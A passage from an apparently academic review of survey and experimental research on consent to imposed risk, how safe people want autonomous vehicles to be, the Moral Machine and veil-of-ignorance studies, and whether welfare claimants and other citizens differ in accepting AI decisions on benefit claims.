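A note to the article makes this conclusion less secure. When the researchers also limited the analysis to strategies with a 95 percent chance of success, only 527 remained. Consent still raised ratings of these strategies, significantly when almost all the Braam agreed, but had no significant effect on forced choices. With about 130 strategies at each level of consent, the test could easily have missed an effect of 10 percentage points. A harmless strategy that is almost certain to work will also be chosen over most alternatives whether or not the Braam consent, so consent can add little. The evidence that consent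 matters for a harmless and nearly certain rescue therefore comes only from the ratings.

The options also gave no figures for American losses or for what would happen after the rescue. Some respondents may have expected an army to get home sooner if it was welcome. That would be a prudent reason to care about consent, and fixing the chance of success does not rule it out.

The principle is weaker than the one most philosophers defend. Respondents seem to have treated the Braam's consent as a good reason for a rescue, but not as a requirement. Support rose steadily with the share of Braam who agreed, with no jump at a majority, and respondents traded consent off against lives and success. If they had thought the Braam had a right to veto their own rescue, they would have rejected every strategy that most Braam opposed.

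The effect of consent did not differ significantly by party, gender, race or religion. That is unusual in this field, where conservatives and liberals disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The effect also counts against the idea that Americans are indifferent to foreigners, since respondents who didn't care about the Braam would have had no reason to care what the Braam wanted.

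### Consent to danger

The Braam agreed to a rescue, which is different from agreeing to a danger for somebody else's benefit. A passenger who boards a driverless taxi accepts some risk in return for a journey, and people may think that her consent partly excuses the company if she is hurt. This kind of consent should matter more as the danger grows. Suppose that *c* is the share of the Braam who consent, *D* is the number of Braam deaths, and consent affects support for a strategy in two ways:

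$$\text{support}=\text{other features}+\gamma c-\delta(1-\theta c)D$$

The term *γ* is what consent adds regardless of the harm, and *δ* is what each death costs when nobody has agreed. The term *θ* is the extent to which consent excuses each death. Moving from no consent to full consent then raises support by

$$\gamma+\theta\delta D$$

If consent excuses harm, *θ* is above zero and the effect of consent grows with the number of deaths. Dill and colleagues expected consent to matter more as deaths rose, but found no sign that it did. In the ratings, an intermediate level of consent had a smaller effect when 2,000 Braam would die than when none would. Dill and colleagues suggest very great harm overshadows other considerations. Ratings of the deadliest strategies may also have bunched near the bottom of the scale, where consent could not raise them much.

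Respondents therefore seem more likely to have believed that people should have a say in their own rescue than that consent makes their deaths more acceptable. Consistent with this, Braam deaths reduced support about as much as deaths in the ethnic majority, although the Braam stood to gain from the operation and often many of them had agreed to it. But respondents did not learn whether the Braam who would die had consented, and they may have assumed that many had not.

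*Inconstant Care* provides better evidence about consent to danger. It found that people who thought soldiers had consented to the risk were less inclined to put them ahead of foreign civilians. These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so respondents may have held them partly to justify views they already had.

A conjoint experiment on the AI-steered cargo drones described earlier could test this directly. It would vary whether the people under the route had agreed to the flights and how many of them would die in crashes each year, while keeping the benefit to them the same. If consent excuses harm, it should increase respondents' tolerance most on the routes with the most deaths.

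### How safe people want autonomous vehicles to be

Autonomous vehicles separate choice from control. A driver chooses the trip and controls the car, while a passenger in an autonomous vehicle chooses the trip but controls nothing. A pedestrian controls only her own movements and has little say over which vehicles pass her.

By Starr's reasoning, autonomous vehicles should be acceptable as soon as they are as safe as human drivers, because they promise extra benefits such as less pollution. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, found that people want them to be much safer than that. For the main survey, interviewers collected 1,048 usable responses in parks, shopping malls and other public places in China and South Korea. Each participant considered a future with either human-driven or self-driving vehicles and rated how acceptable various levels of risk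 would be, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people.

Nobody had to say how many times safer a machine should be. The researchers worked it out by fitting a line to the share of participants, *A*, who found each frequency of deaths, *f*, easy to accept or fully acceptable:

$$A=\alpha-\beta\log_{10} f$$

They then compared the frequencies at which the same share of people accepted each kind of vehicle. Half the South Korean participants accepted 10 deaths per million people a year from human drivers, but only 2.2 from self-driving vehicles, a ratio of about 4.5. In China, the figures were 2.1 and 0.5, or about 4.2. Averaged over acceptance rates from 30 to 80 percent, the ratio was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. It was lower for injuries, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for accidents that only damaged property, at 3.5 in both countries. Liu and his co-authors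 conclude that people want self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

In a further survey, 120 South Koreans rated the risks of a self-driving taxi described as five times as safe as the average human driver. They found these risks about as acceptable as another group had found those of an ordinary taxi, with scores of 4.61 and 4.62 out of 10. This supports the estimate but does not confirm the exact figure, because the taxi studies tested only equal safety and fivefold safety. A taxi that was three times as safe might have scored just as well.

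Lack of choice cannot easily explain these demands. When Liu and colleagues described two taxis as equally safe, Chinese students rated the risks of the human-driven one as more acceptable, by 5.44 to 4.71, and South Korean students did the same. In both taxis, passengers choose the ride but do not steer. The self-driving taxi aroused far more fear, but a statistical analysis linked its lower acceptability to trust rather than fear. That analysis cannot prove cause and effect. Some participants may have wanted a margin of error because they doubted that the self-driving taxi was as safe as the researchers said.

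The multiples are also far smaller than Starr's factor of a thousand. Starr compared chosen with imposed risks, whereas Liu and colleagues compared machines with human drivers, so the figures measure different things. But few people would take taxis if lack of control alone made a risk hundreds of times less acceptable.

### The lives at stake in a higher standard

A demand for fivefold safety could cost many lives if regulators enforced it. If autonomous vehicles replaced all human drivers and were *m* times as safe, the number of deaths prevented each year would be

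$$N\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

where *N* is the present number. The World Health Organization estimated in 2016 that about 1.25 million people die on the world's roads each year, a figure that Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018) cite in *Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*. The estimate is now dated, but it gives a sense of scale.

| Safety compared with human drivers | Deaths prevented a year | Deaths remaining |
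|---|---|---|
| Twice as safe | 625,000 | 625,000 |
| Four times as safe | 937,500 | 312,500 |
| Five times as safe | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

A fleet that was only twice as safe would thus prevent more than 60 percent as many deaths as one that was five times as safe, yet it would fall well short of the standard in these surveys. Each year of waiting would mean 625,000 deaths that the less safe fleet could have prevented. This is an upper limit, because no fleet could replace every human driver at once. If autonomous vehicles did a tenth of all driving, the loss would be about 62,500 lives a year.

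The policy researchers Kalra and Groves argue for allowing autonomous vehicles on the road early. They estimated that allowing them when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 years. Early use would also give the vehicles the driving experience they need to improve. Liu and colleagues reply that an early launch could backfire because people react more strongly to crashes involving autonomous vehicles than to other crashes.

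By the table's rough figures, introducing the twice-as-safe fleet ten years early would save 6.25 million lives. A backlash would cancel this gain only if it kept a five-times-as-safe fleet off the roads for more than six years.

It is also uncertain whether people would refuse the twice-as-safe fleet. In South Korea, the actual road death rate was about eight times the rate that half of the participants there found acceptable for human drivers. In China, it was about 90 times the acceptable rate. Both countries still allow driving, so people evidently tolerate a risk they call unacceptable when they need what comes with it. Liu and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between today's deaths and half as many caused by machines. Many people who reject a number on a questionnaire might accept it if they faced that choice.

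### Passengers and pedestrians

Most surveys about autonomous vehicles treat the public as future passengers. Hulse and colleagues also asked 925 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being pedestrians. Participants rated the risk of an accident from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), and the researchers weighted the answers to match the population's balance of men and women.

| Point of view | Human-operated | Autonomous |
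|---|---|---|
| Passenger in a car | 2.90 | 3.18 |
| Pedestrian near cars | 3.52 | 3.20 |
| Passenger on a train | 1.71 | 1.72 |

Participants thought autonomous cars would be more dangerous than human-driven ones for passengers, but less dangerous for pedestrians. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people saw machines as especially threatening when they had not chosen to deal with them. Participants may have expected the cars to put pedestrians' safety first. Another possible reason is that pedestrians already depend on strangers' driving, and may prefer a machine to a driver who is drunk or looking at a phone.

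Control did not have the expected effect either. Participants rated driving a car (2.98) about as risky as being driven by someone else (2.90). Cycling, which people choose and largely control, received the highest rating (5.20).

These are perceptions of risk, however, and a pedestrian who considers autonomous cars safe may still object that nobody consulted her. Only 3 percent of participants opposed the cars outright, and another 7 percent opposed them unless a human could take over. Each additional point of perceived danger to pedestrians roughly doubled the odds that a participant was opposed outright instead of undecided, while perceived danger to passengers made no clear difference. People may therefore base their opposition on the risk to those outside the car. But this result depends on a very small number of opponents, some of whom may have rated the danger as high because they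 already disliked the cars.

The survey took place in 2016, when hardly any participants could have met an autonomous car on the street. In Pittsburgh, companies were already testing such cars on public roads when the city surveyed more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists in 2021. Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, reanalysed the answers and found that people who knew more about the technology considered it safer. Among car owners, the average safety rating on a five-point scale was 2.8 for those not at all familiar with the technology and 4.0 for those extremely familiar with it. The average across all of Bedekar's groups was about 3.7, so most of these road users do not seem to have felt that the tests put them in great danger.

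Familiarity may have reassured people, or enthusiasts may have learned more about the cars. The respondents also chose to answer a survey on the subject, and their ratings measure perceived safety, not whether residents agreed to the tests.

A passenger can consent by booking a ride, but a company cannot ask every pedestrian its cars will pass. Residents can in practice agree only as a group, through a council or a referendum, so they are more like the Braam than like a climber. If Americans judged local consent to driverless taxis as they judged consent to the rescue, outsiders would give more support to a service that 60 percent of residents wanted than to one that 40 percent wanted. A narrow majority in favour would raise that support only slightly more than a large minority would, and many people would still weigh residents' wishes against the number of expected deaths.

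## Whether people accept for themselves the risks they approve for others

Most surveys about war ask people to judge dangers they will never face. An American who approves a strike on an Afghan village does not live there, so her answer cannot show whether she would apply the same standard if her own life were at risk. Autonomous vehicles make this easier to test, because nearly everyone is a passenger at some times and a pedestrian at others. Someone who sincerely believes that a car should save as many people as possible should hold that view in both roles.

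### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked people about an autonomous vehicle that can avoid running over a group of pedestrians only by swerving into an obstacle, which would kill its passenger. A "minimising" car is programmed to keep the number of deaths as low as possible, so it would swerve, while a "protective" car is programmed to always put its passenger first and would stay on course.

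Between June and November 2015, the researchers ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 US residents. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks whose workers may not represent the US population, and paid them 25 cents each.

| Survey | People | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill 10 pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
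| 2 | 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of saving one pedestrian; approval was high from five upwards |
| 3 | 259 | How likely would you be to buy each car (1 to 100)? | Median of 50 for the protective car, 19 for a minimising car that would sacrifice a relative too |
| 4 | 267 | Divide 100 points between the programs | The minimising car got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
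| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice (0 to 100)? | The average was below 50 in every version |
| 6 | 393 | How likely would you be to buy a car with and without such a law? | Median of 59 without it, 21 with it |

The moral judgements were fairly impartial. Even when people in the third survey imagined a relative beside them in the car, they rated the sacrifice at about 60 on a 100-point scale of morality. But they did not want to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers. According to *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the published paper, people were also more likely to buy a car that protected its passengers when they imagined a relative riding in it.

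The fourth survey is weaker evidence of selfishness than it first appears. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also titled *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, say that participants in these surveys read about three programs: a minimising one, a protective one and one that chose at random. The typical respondent gave the minimising car 33 points when choosing for herself, which is what each program would get in an even split, so she had become less enthusiastic about it without rejecting it.

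The fifth survey suggests that some people were not being hypocritical. Respondents found the sacrifice equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it, with a median rating of 70, yet on average they opposed a legal requirement for either. Many people admire someone who dies to save strangers without thinking that everyone has a duty to do the same. A person with this view can praise the minimising car and decline to buy one. It is harder to excuse such a person for wanting other people to have one, as many in the fourth survey did.

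### Why this is a social dilemma

Bonnefon and his co-authors call the pattern a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by breaking a rule that would leave everyone better off if all followed it. In an invented example, everyone in a large city owns an autonomous car and also walks. A few crashes a year force a choice between killing one passenger and killing ten pedestrians. Each resident has a one in a million chance per year of being the passenger in such a crash, and therefore a ten in a million chance of being one of the pedestrians. The table gives each resident's yearly risk of dying in these crashes, per million.

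| Her own car | Other cars are protective | Other cars are minimising |
|---|---|---|
| Protective | 10 | 0 |
| Minimising | 11 | 1 |

A buyer is slightly safer in a protective car, whatever other people buy. But if everyone buys one for that reason, each person faces a risk of 10 in a million instead of 1 in a million.

A law requiring harm-minimising cars would solve the problem, and even a purely selfish resident should vote for it, since it would cut her own risk by nine tenths. Yet most survey respondents disliked the idea. Self-interest alone therefore cannot explain their answers, unless they misjudged their own risk, perhaps by picturing themselves only inside the car, as the questions invited them to do. They may also distrust the government with such decisions, or believe that a sacrifice should be voluntary.

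Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could cost lives by putting people off autonomous vehicles altogether. Suppose that each autonomous car saves *d* lives by driving more safely than a person, and that a minimising program saves *e* more. If the median answers in the sixth survey were actual sales, the law would save more lives only when

$$21(d+e) > 59d, \qquad \text{that is, when } e > 1.8d$$

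The program would have to save almost twice as many lives as all the car's other safety advantages, which is very unlikely because such crashes are rare. Even if the law reduced sales by only 10 percent, the program would have to save more than 11 percent as many lives as those other advantages. The argument is strong if the law has any noticeable effect on sales, but survey answers are poor evidence that it would. The respondents had just read about a car that kills its owner, and the researchers say that the gap reflects opinion at the very start of a public debate.

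*Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (Huang, 2019) found evidence that the presence of a law can influence people's moral judgement of a driverless car that sacrifices its passenger. Attitudes to a proposed law may therefore be a poor guide to attitudes after it passes.

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff, Rahwan and several colleagues launched the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom an autonomous vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 accidents. In each, the car would kill one of two groups of one to five characters, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

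The design resembled a conjoint experiment with nine features. The characters could be humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status. Pedestrians could cross legally or illegally, and sparing a group could require the car to swerve or stay on course.

The Moral Machine cannot show whether people would sacrifice a foreigner to save a compatriot, because the researchers did not vary the characters' nationality. Some accidents included criminals, doctors or pregnant women, but no character was identified as a foreigner. The researchers also did not vary whether respondents were related to the victims. The study does compare countries, but only by respondents' locations.

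Awad and his co-authors found that visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The average marginal component effect of age was 0.49, which means that visitors spared the young about three quarters of the time when a young group faced an old one. Visitors also tended to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally, and they had weaker but clear preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status. Almost half a million visitors answered questions about themselves. None of the six characteristics the researchers examined, such as sex, income and religiosity, reversed any of the nine preferences.

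Visitors to the Moral Machine had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. This counts somewhat against the view that consent makes a death more acceptable, since passengers chose to ride in the car and pedestrians did not choose to be near it. Visitors may have thought that anyone who crosses a road also accepts some danger, or that a passenger in a driverless car has no more control over it than a pedestrian does. Germany's official ethics code for automated driving gives more weight to consent, or something like it, by stating that those who create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

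The researchers sorted 130 countries into three groups by the similarity of their answers. The "Western" group contains North America and much of Europe. The "Eastern" group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" group consists mainly of Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern group, where people also cared more about sparing women and less about sparing humans over pets. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

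All three groups had an about equally weak preference for sparing pedestrians. People across much of the world seem to agree that whether someone is inside or outside the car should not matter much. But they judged these accidents as onlookers, so their answers show which rule they would impose on others, not whether they would accept it as passengers.

### Forced choices and equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore people's sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned some participants to choose which of two groups a car should save, as on the Moral Machine, and gave others a third option, to treat both groups equally.

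When people had to choose whom to save, they gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's visitors, with 87.7 percent saving women over men. But when equal treatment was an option, 97.9 percent chose it for men and women. About 80 percent chose it for children and elderly people, although age had produced one of the strongest preferences on the website. In another survey, nine in ten people preferred a car that considered only the situation, such as how many people were at risk, over one that also considered those people's age, sex and status.

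In *Reply to* (2020), Awad and colleagues objected to the wording. In the first two options, the car would "kill" one group to save the other, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. They argued that the third would be much less attractive if it were worded as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this and run another survey in which the third option mentioned killing. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent). But Awad and colleagues pointed out that the new wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. A slim majority now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law.

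The reply also presents new data from sliders that visitors to the Moral Machine could set after their 13 decisions. There was one for each feature, with equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 people who used them, most still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people who crossed legally. Equal treatment was the most common setting for sex, fitness and social status. This evidence is useful because the sliders did not use the word "kill". But each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made, which may have nudged people to repeat those choices.

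The two teams disagree mainly about age. Both found that the most common answer was to treat passengers and pedestrians equally, and that people want to save the larger group. This is close to an impartial rule of saving the most lives regardless of who is in the car.

Paulo, Bigman and others argue in more recent work that equal treatment can mean several things. A car that had to hit either a child or a pensioner could toss a coin or always stay in its lane, and either policy would treat the two equally. Tossing a coin between one person and ten would also give everybody an equal chance, but more people would die on average than if the car always spared the ten. They propose asking about impartiality instead.

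Bigman and Gray note that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims, the results might have revealed a racial bias, but would not have shown that people want cars to act on it. A forced choice between a compatriot and a foreigner would have the same limitation. A better survey would also let respondents say that the car should ignore nationality. If nearly everyone chose that option, any preference for compatriots in the forced choices would be a bias that people do not endorse, like the preference that respondents on Afghan deaths had but called morally problematic.

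### Who answered, and how realistic the crashes are

The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, and its huge sample does not correct for this. Its tiny margins of error reflect only chance, not the differences between people who seek out such a website and people who never hear of it. The researchers adjusted for some demographic differences and describe the sample as close to the "tech-savvy population" likely to adopt the cars early, so it is more informative about future passengers than about the pedestrians who will share the road with them. Bigman and Gray's forced-choice questions gave similar results in samples that roughly matched the American and British populations. This suggests that self-selection did not badly distort the answers, at least in those two countries.

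Critics also object that such crashes hardly ever happen. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare they are, since drivers who die cannot describe their choices and survivors may not have noticed they had a choice. They also argue that a car needs a rule even for rare cases. This is a fair answer for an engineer, but rarity matters a great deal to a buyer. In the invented city, choosing a minimising car adds a risk of one in a million per year, which many people would accept if it made them feel better about their purchase. A survey that asks them to imagine the car killing them makes that risk seem certain.

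The scenarios also assume that the car knows exactly who will die. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (Kahl, 2021) describes an experiment by Meder and colleagues that dropped this assumption. A car had a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of hitting a pedestrian if it braked in its lane. It could swerve to avoid the pedestrian, but might then hit a bystander. When both risks were 50 percent, most of the 872 participants preferred the car to stay in its lane. When the risk to the bystander was unknown, they wanted an autonomous car to stay even if it had an 80 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian, though they did not ask the same of human drivers. So people do not simply minimise expected deaths when the facts are uncertain.

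Cars distribute smaller risks all the time. A car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming lorries, which makes the cyclist safer and the passenger a little less safe. Surveys about how much room to leave would cover a choice that comes up on every trip, without requiring anyone to imagine dying.

### Choosing without knowing one's role

If people favour protective cars because they picture themselves inside, hiding their role should change their answers. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a similar thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, in which people choose a society's rules without knowing their place in it. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the rule with the best average result. Rawls thought they would instead protect whoever ended up worst off.

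Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested this with a dilemma about an autonomous vehicle. Participants imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger and a nine in ten chance of being one of the pedestrians. They would have a 90 percent chance of surviving if the car swerved and a 10 percent chance if it stayed on course, so the selfish choice behind the veil was to swerve. Participants who had first reasoned this way made more choices that would save the most lives when they later considered a policy for autonomous vehicles without the veil. In the same project, a similar exercise made people more likely to choose the more effective charity for a real donation, so the method can affect more than hypothetical answers. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, found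 that this reasoning also made people less self-serving about who should receive scarce medical care during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The evidence above doesn't show what people would buy. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, 2021) measured purchases as well as approval in three experiments with 300 people each. Some participants read that they were the only passenger in a car heading for 10 pedestrians, while others read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians. In the first two experiments, participants divided a budget of £50,000 between a minimising car and a protective one. In the third, they rated how willing they were to buy and ride in each. The table shows the score for the minimising car minus the score for the protective car.

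| Measure | Passenger only | Passenger or pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Moral rating, first experiment | +1.21 | +5.00 |
| Spending, first experiment | −£10,040 | +£30,027 |
| Spending, second experiment | −£5,973 | +£28,360 |
| Willingness to buy, third experiment | −1.09 | +2.86 |
| Willingness to ride, third experiment | −1.27 | +2.90 |

(The spending figures are for people who imagined themselves in the crash. Some others read about a stranger.)

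Much like Bonnefon's respondents, people who imagined being only passengers approved of the minimising car but preferred to buy the other one. When they imagined that they could be in either role, they approved of the minimising car more strongly and also wanted to buy it. In the first experiment, they spent about £40,000 of their budget on it, up from about £20,000.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the original conflict came from showing people only one side of the crash, and that better advertising could remove it. But their scenario also changes the incentives. A buyer rides in her own car, but when she is on foot, the danger comes from other people's cars. In the payoff table for the invented city, her choice of program therefore has no effect on her risk as a pedestrian. But the experiment describes a single car that could kill her in either role, so participants were in effect choosing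 a program for every car, as voters do. The results are good evidence that people like the minimising rule when it applies to everyone, but they do not show that buyers would choose it for themselves once they understood that their choice affects only their own car.

The experiments also had no group that imagined being only pedestrians, so we cannot tell whether people became more impartial because they considered both roles or only because they were reminded that a car might hit them.

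An Italian study did separate the roles. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) asked 239 people what a car should do when an unavoidable crash endangered its passenger and three pedestrians. The minimising option gave the passenger a 1 percent chance of survival and each pedestrian 99 percent. The protective option gave the passenger and one pedestrian 99 percent and the other two pedestrians 1 percent each. A third option, in the spirit of Rawls, spread the risk by giving the passenger 42 percent, two pedestrians 38 percent each and the third 90 percent.

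These chances add up to an expected 2.98 survivors for the minimising option, 2.00 for the protective one and 2.08 for spreading the risk. Everyone first chose without knowing which chance belonged to whom, then learned which belonged to the passenger and which to the pedestrians, and finally learned their own role.

| What respondents knew | Minimise deaths | Spread the risk | Protect the passenger |
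|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's role | 64% | 33% | 4% |
| Everyone's role but their own | 52% | 42% | 6% |
| That they were the passenger | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| That they were a pedestrian | 72% | 23% | 5% |

Once people learned their role, pedestrians were more than twice as likely as passengers to choose the minimising option, which would almost certainly save the pedestrians. But passengers were not simply selfish, since only 28 percent chose the option that would almost certainly save passengers. The largest group of passengers chose to spread the risk, which raised their own chance of survival from 1 to 42 percent but increased expected deaths by 0.9.

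About 50 percent of passengers and pedestrians combined chose the minimising option, almost the same as the 52 percent who chose it just before they learned their roles. In this study, the veil mainly removed the disagreement between the two groups and barely raised overall support for saving the most lives. However, participants answered all three questions in a fixed order, and Bruno and colleagues conclude that the order in which people receive information seems to matter. Some passengers may have stuck with their earlier answer to appear consistent, in which case the true split between passengers and pedestrians is wider than the study found.

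In four experiments, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021, *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*) found that passengers, pedestrians and observers prefer different actions, and that people favour themselves even when another option would clearly save more lives. As the number of lives at stake rose, more people chose to save the larger group. In a fifth experiment, the researchers found no sign that a wish to look good had distorted the answers.

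Zackova and Romportl (2018), in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, randomly assigned 430 Czechs to imagine either sitting in an autonomous car or voting in a referendum on how all such cars should behave. They concluded that the referendum version was less biased and recommended it for public consultations. It is a sensible choice for deciding on a law, but it would be of little use to a carmaker trying to predict sales.

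These experiments support a position between impartiality and hypocrisy: most people seem to believe in saving more lives, and many give up some of their own safety to do so, but they apply that principle less strictly when they know they will bear the harm. A veil of ignorance, where people judge a risk without knowing whether it will fall on them, is easier to imagine for roads than for a welfare algorithm, because drivers also walk but many voters never expect to claim benefits.

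### What real choices would settle

Awad and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers could not yet observe consumers' actual choices between such cars. The most direct test would be for a carmaker to sell both programs at the same price and tell buyers how each affects the yearly risk to passengers and to people outside the car. If most buyers still chose the protective program when it lowered their own risk by only one in a million, Bonnefon and colleagues would be right about the market. If buyers were indifferent or chose the minimising program, survey respondents' reluctance would have come from having to imagine their own deaths.

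Researchers would also need to know how the same people vote, because sales figures cannot distinguish between two kinds of people who buy protective cars. A buyer who votes to require minimising cars for everyone accepts the rule, and only refuses to follow it alone. A buyer who votes against the law but still hopes that others will choose minimising cars wants them to bear a risk that she will not bear herself.

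People already face a version of this choice when they buy a heavy car, which tends to protect the people inside but endanger those it hits. But people also buy heavy cars for space or comfort, and may never think about the danger to others. A referendum on how autonomous vehicles should behave would be easier to interpret than car purchases, especially if researchers surveyed the same voters beforehand. It would show whether people approve a rule that will apply to the cars they ride in as well as the cars that pass them on the street.

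## Whether the public knows what the people exposed to an AI system want

Most voters do not claim benefits, so they can judge a welfare algorithm only by imagining what it would be like to depend on its decisions. Claimants are the exposed group, meaning the people affected by a particular AI system's errors. A national poll is a fair guide to what claimants want if other voters imagine their situation well; otherwise it mostly reflects the wishes of people outside the exposed group.

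Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, tested whether the public knows what the people exposed to an AI system want, using 3,249 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the study, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), gives the example of Smart Check, a program Amsterdam piloted to score welfare applications for risk and send the riskiest to officials for investigation. It disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without a clear reason, and the city suspended it in 2025.

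### Faster decisions and more wrongful rejections

In the first survey, 987 Americans judged 36 AI programs that could replace public servants in handling welfare applications. The sample matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity, and a fifth of participants claimed welfare. Public servants took eight weeks to decide. The programs were one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 percent more people who were entitled to benefits. For each program, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

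The British survey had 1,462 participants, about half of whom claimed Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. The programs were up to three weeks faster than the usual four-week wait, but they produced up to 20 percent more false rejections.

Both speed and accuracy affected the ratings. In a simple version of the researchers' model, a participant's rating is

$$\text{rating}=a+s\,w-r\,x$$

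where *w* is the number of weeks saved, *x* is the percentage of extra false rejections, and *a*, *s* and *r* are constants. A program that saves one more week is equally attractive if *x* rises by *s*/*r*. That ratio was 2.4 percentage points in the United States and 5 in Britain.

These rates describe how people compare one AI program with another, not whether they would accept either. When a program was as fast and accurate as public servants, British participants gave it an average of 45.4, slightly favoring the public servants. The model predicts that a program that was a week faster but made 5 percent more false rejections would also score about 45. People were willing to trade accuracy for speed, but on average they would still have preferred a human to decide.

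The third survey was a conjoint experiment in which 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. They accepted about 0.2 percent more false rejections for each 1 percent cut in the waiting time. The earlier surveys give almost the same figure. To save a week, Americans accepted 2.4 percent more false rejections and Britons accepted 5 percent more. A week is 12.5 percent of the American wait and 25 percent of the British one, so these come to 0.19 and 0.20 percent more false rejections for each 1 percent cut.

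However, a 10 percent increase in false rejections did not mean the same thing in every survey. In the conjoint, participants read that public servants wrongly rejected 30 percent of applications, and that a 10 percent increase would make this 33 percent. Dong and colleagues treat the figures in the earlier surveys as percentage points, so that a 10 percent increase would turn 30 percent into 40. If 1,000 eligible people applied and the wait fell from eight weeks to seven, participants would have accepted 24 more wrongful rejections at the first survey's rate, but only seven or eight at the conjoint's. Either people were much stricter in the conjoint, or they responded to the percentages on the screen without picturing how many applicants would lose their benefits. In either case, the rates are a poor basis for deciding how many errors an agency should allow.

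### The gap between claimants and everyone else

In all 36 American trade-offs and all 20 British ones, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide. The gap averaged 5.9 points in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. Across trade-offs, it ranged from almost nothing to 12.8 points in the United States and 8.7 in Britain.

A national average would barely register this. With claimants at a fifth of the sample, a gap of 5.9 points lowers it by only 1.2. Suppose that non-claimants give a program 53 on average and claimants give it 47.1. The national average is then

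$$0.8\times 53+0.2\times 47.1\approx 51.8$$

A minister reading this poll would conclude that the public slightly prefers the AI program, although claimants slightly prefer a public servant. If claimants' support for the program fell by ten points, the average would fall by only two.

The gap is still small compared with the disagreement within each group. Scores for the British program that matched public servants had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, about five times the gap. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve with that spread, a randomly chosen claimant would be warier of AI than a randomly chosen non-claimant only about 56 percent of the time. The gap appeared in two countries, which is good evidence that claimants are warier on average, but the surveys do not show that most claimants reject systems that most other people accept. The Max Planck press release overstates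 the result in saying that recipients reject AI decisions "significantly more often", because the scale measured how strongly people preferred one option. A gap of six points matters most when opinion is closely divided, as in the example.

The gap may also have causes other than exposure. Claimants read that they were applying for a benefit, while non-claimants read that someone else in their city was. People might be more cautious about their own application than about a stranger's, whether or not they claim welfare. Claimants probably also differ from other people in income and education. But all the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Claimants who use it may be more comfortable with computers than other claimants, so the true gap could be larger.

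An obvious explanation for claimants' caution is that they care more about wrongful rejections, but the conjoint suggests otherwise.

| Change in the AI program | Effect on claimants' choices (percentage points) | Effect on non-claimants' choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% higher chance of false rejection | −58 | −64 |
| 50% shorter wait | +11 | +19 |

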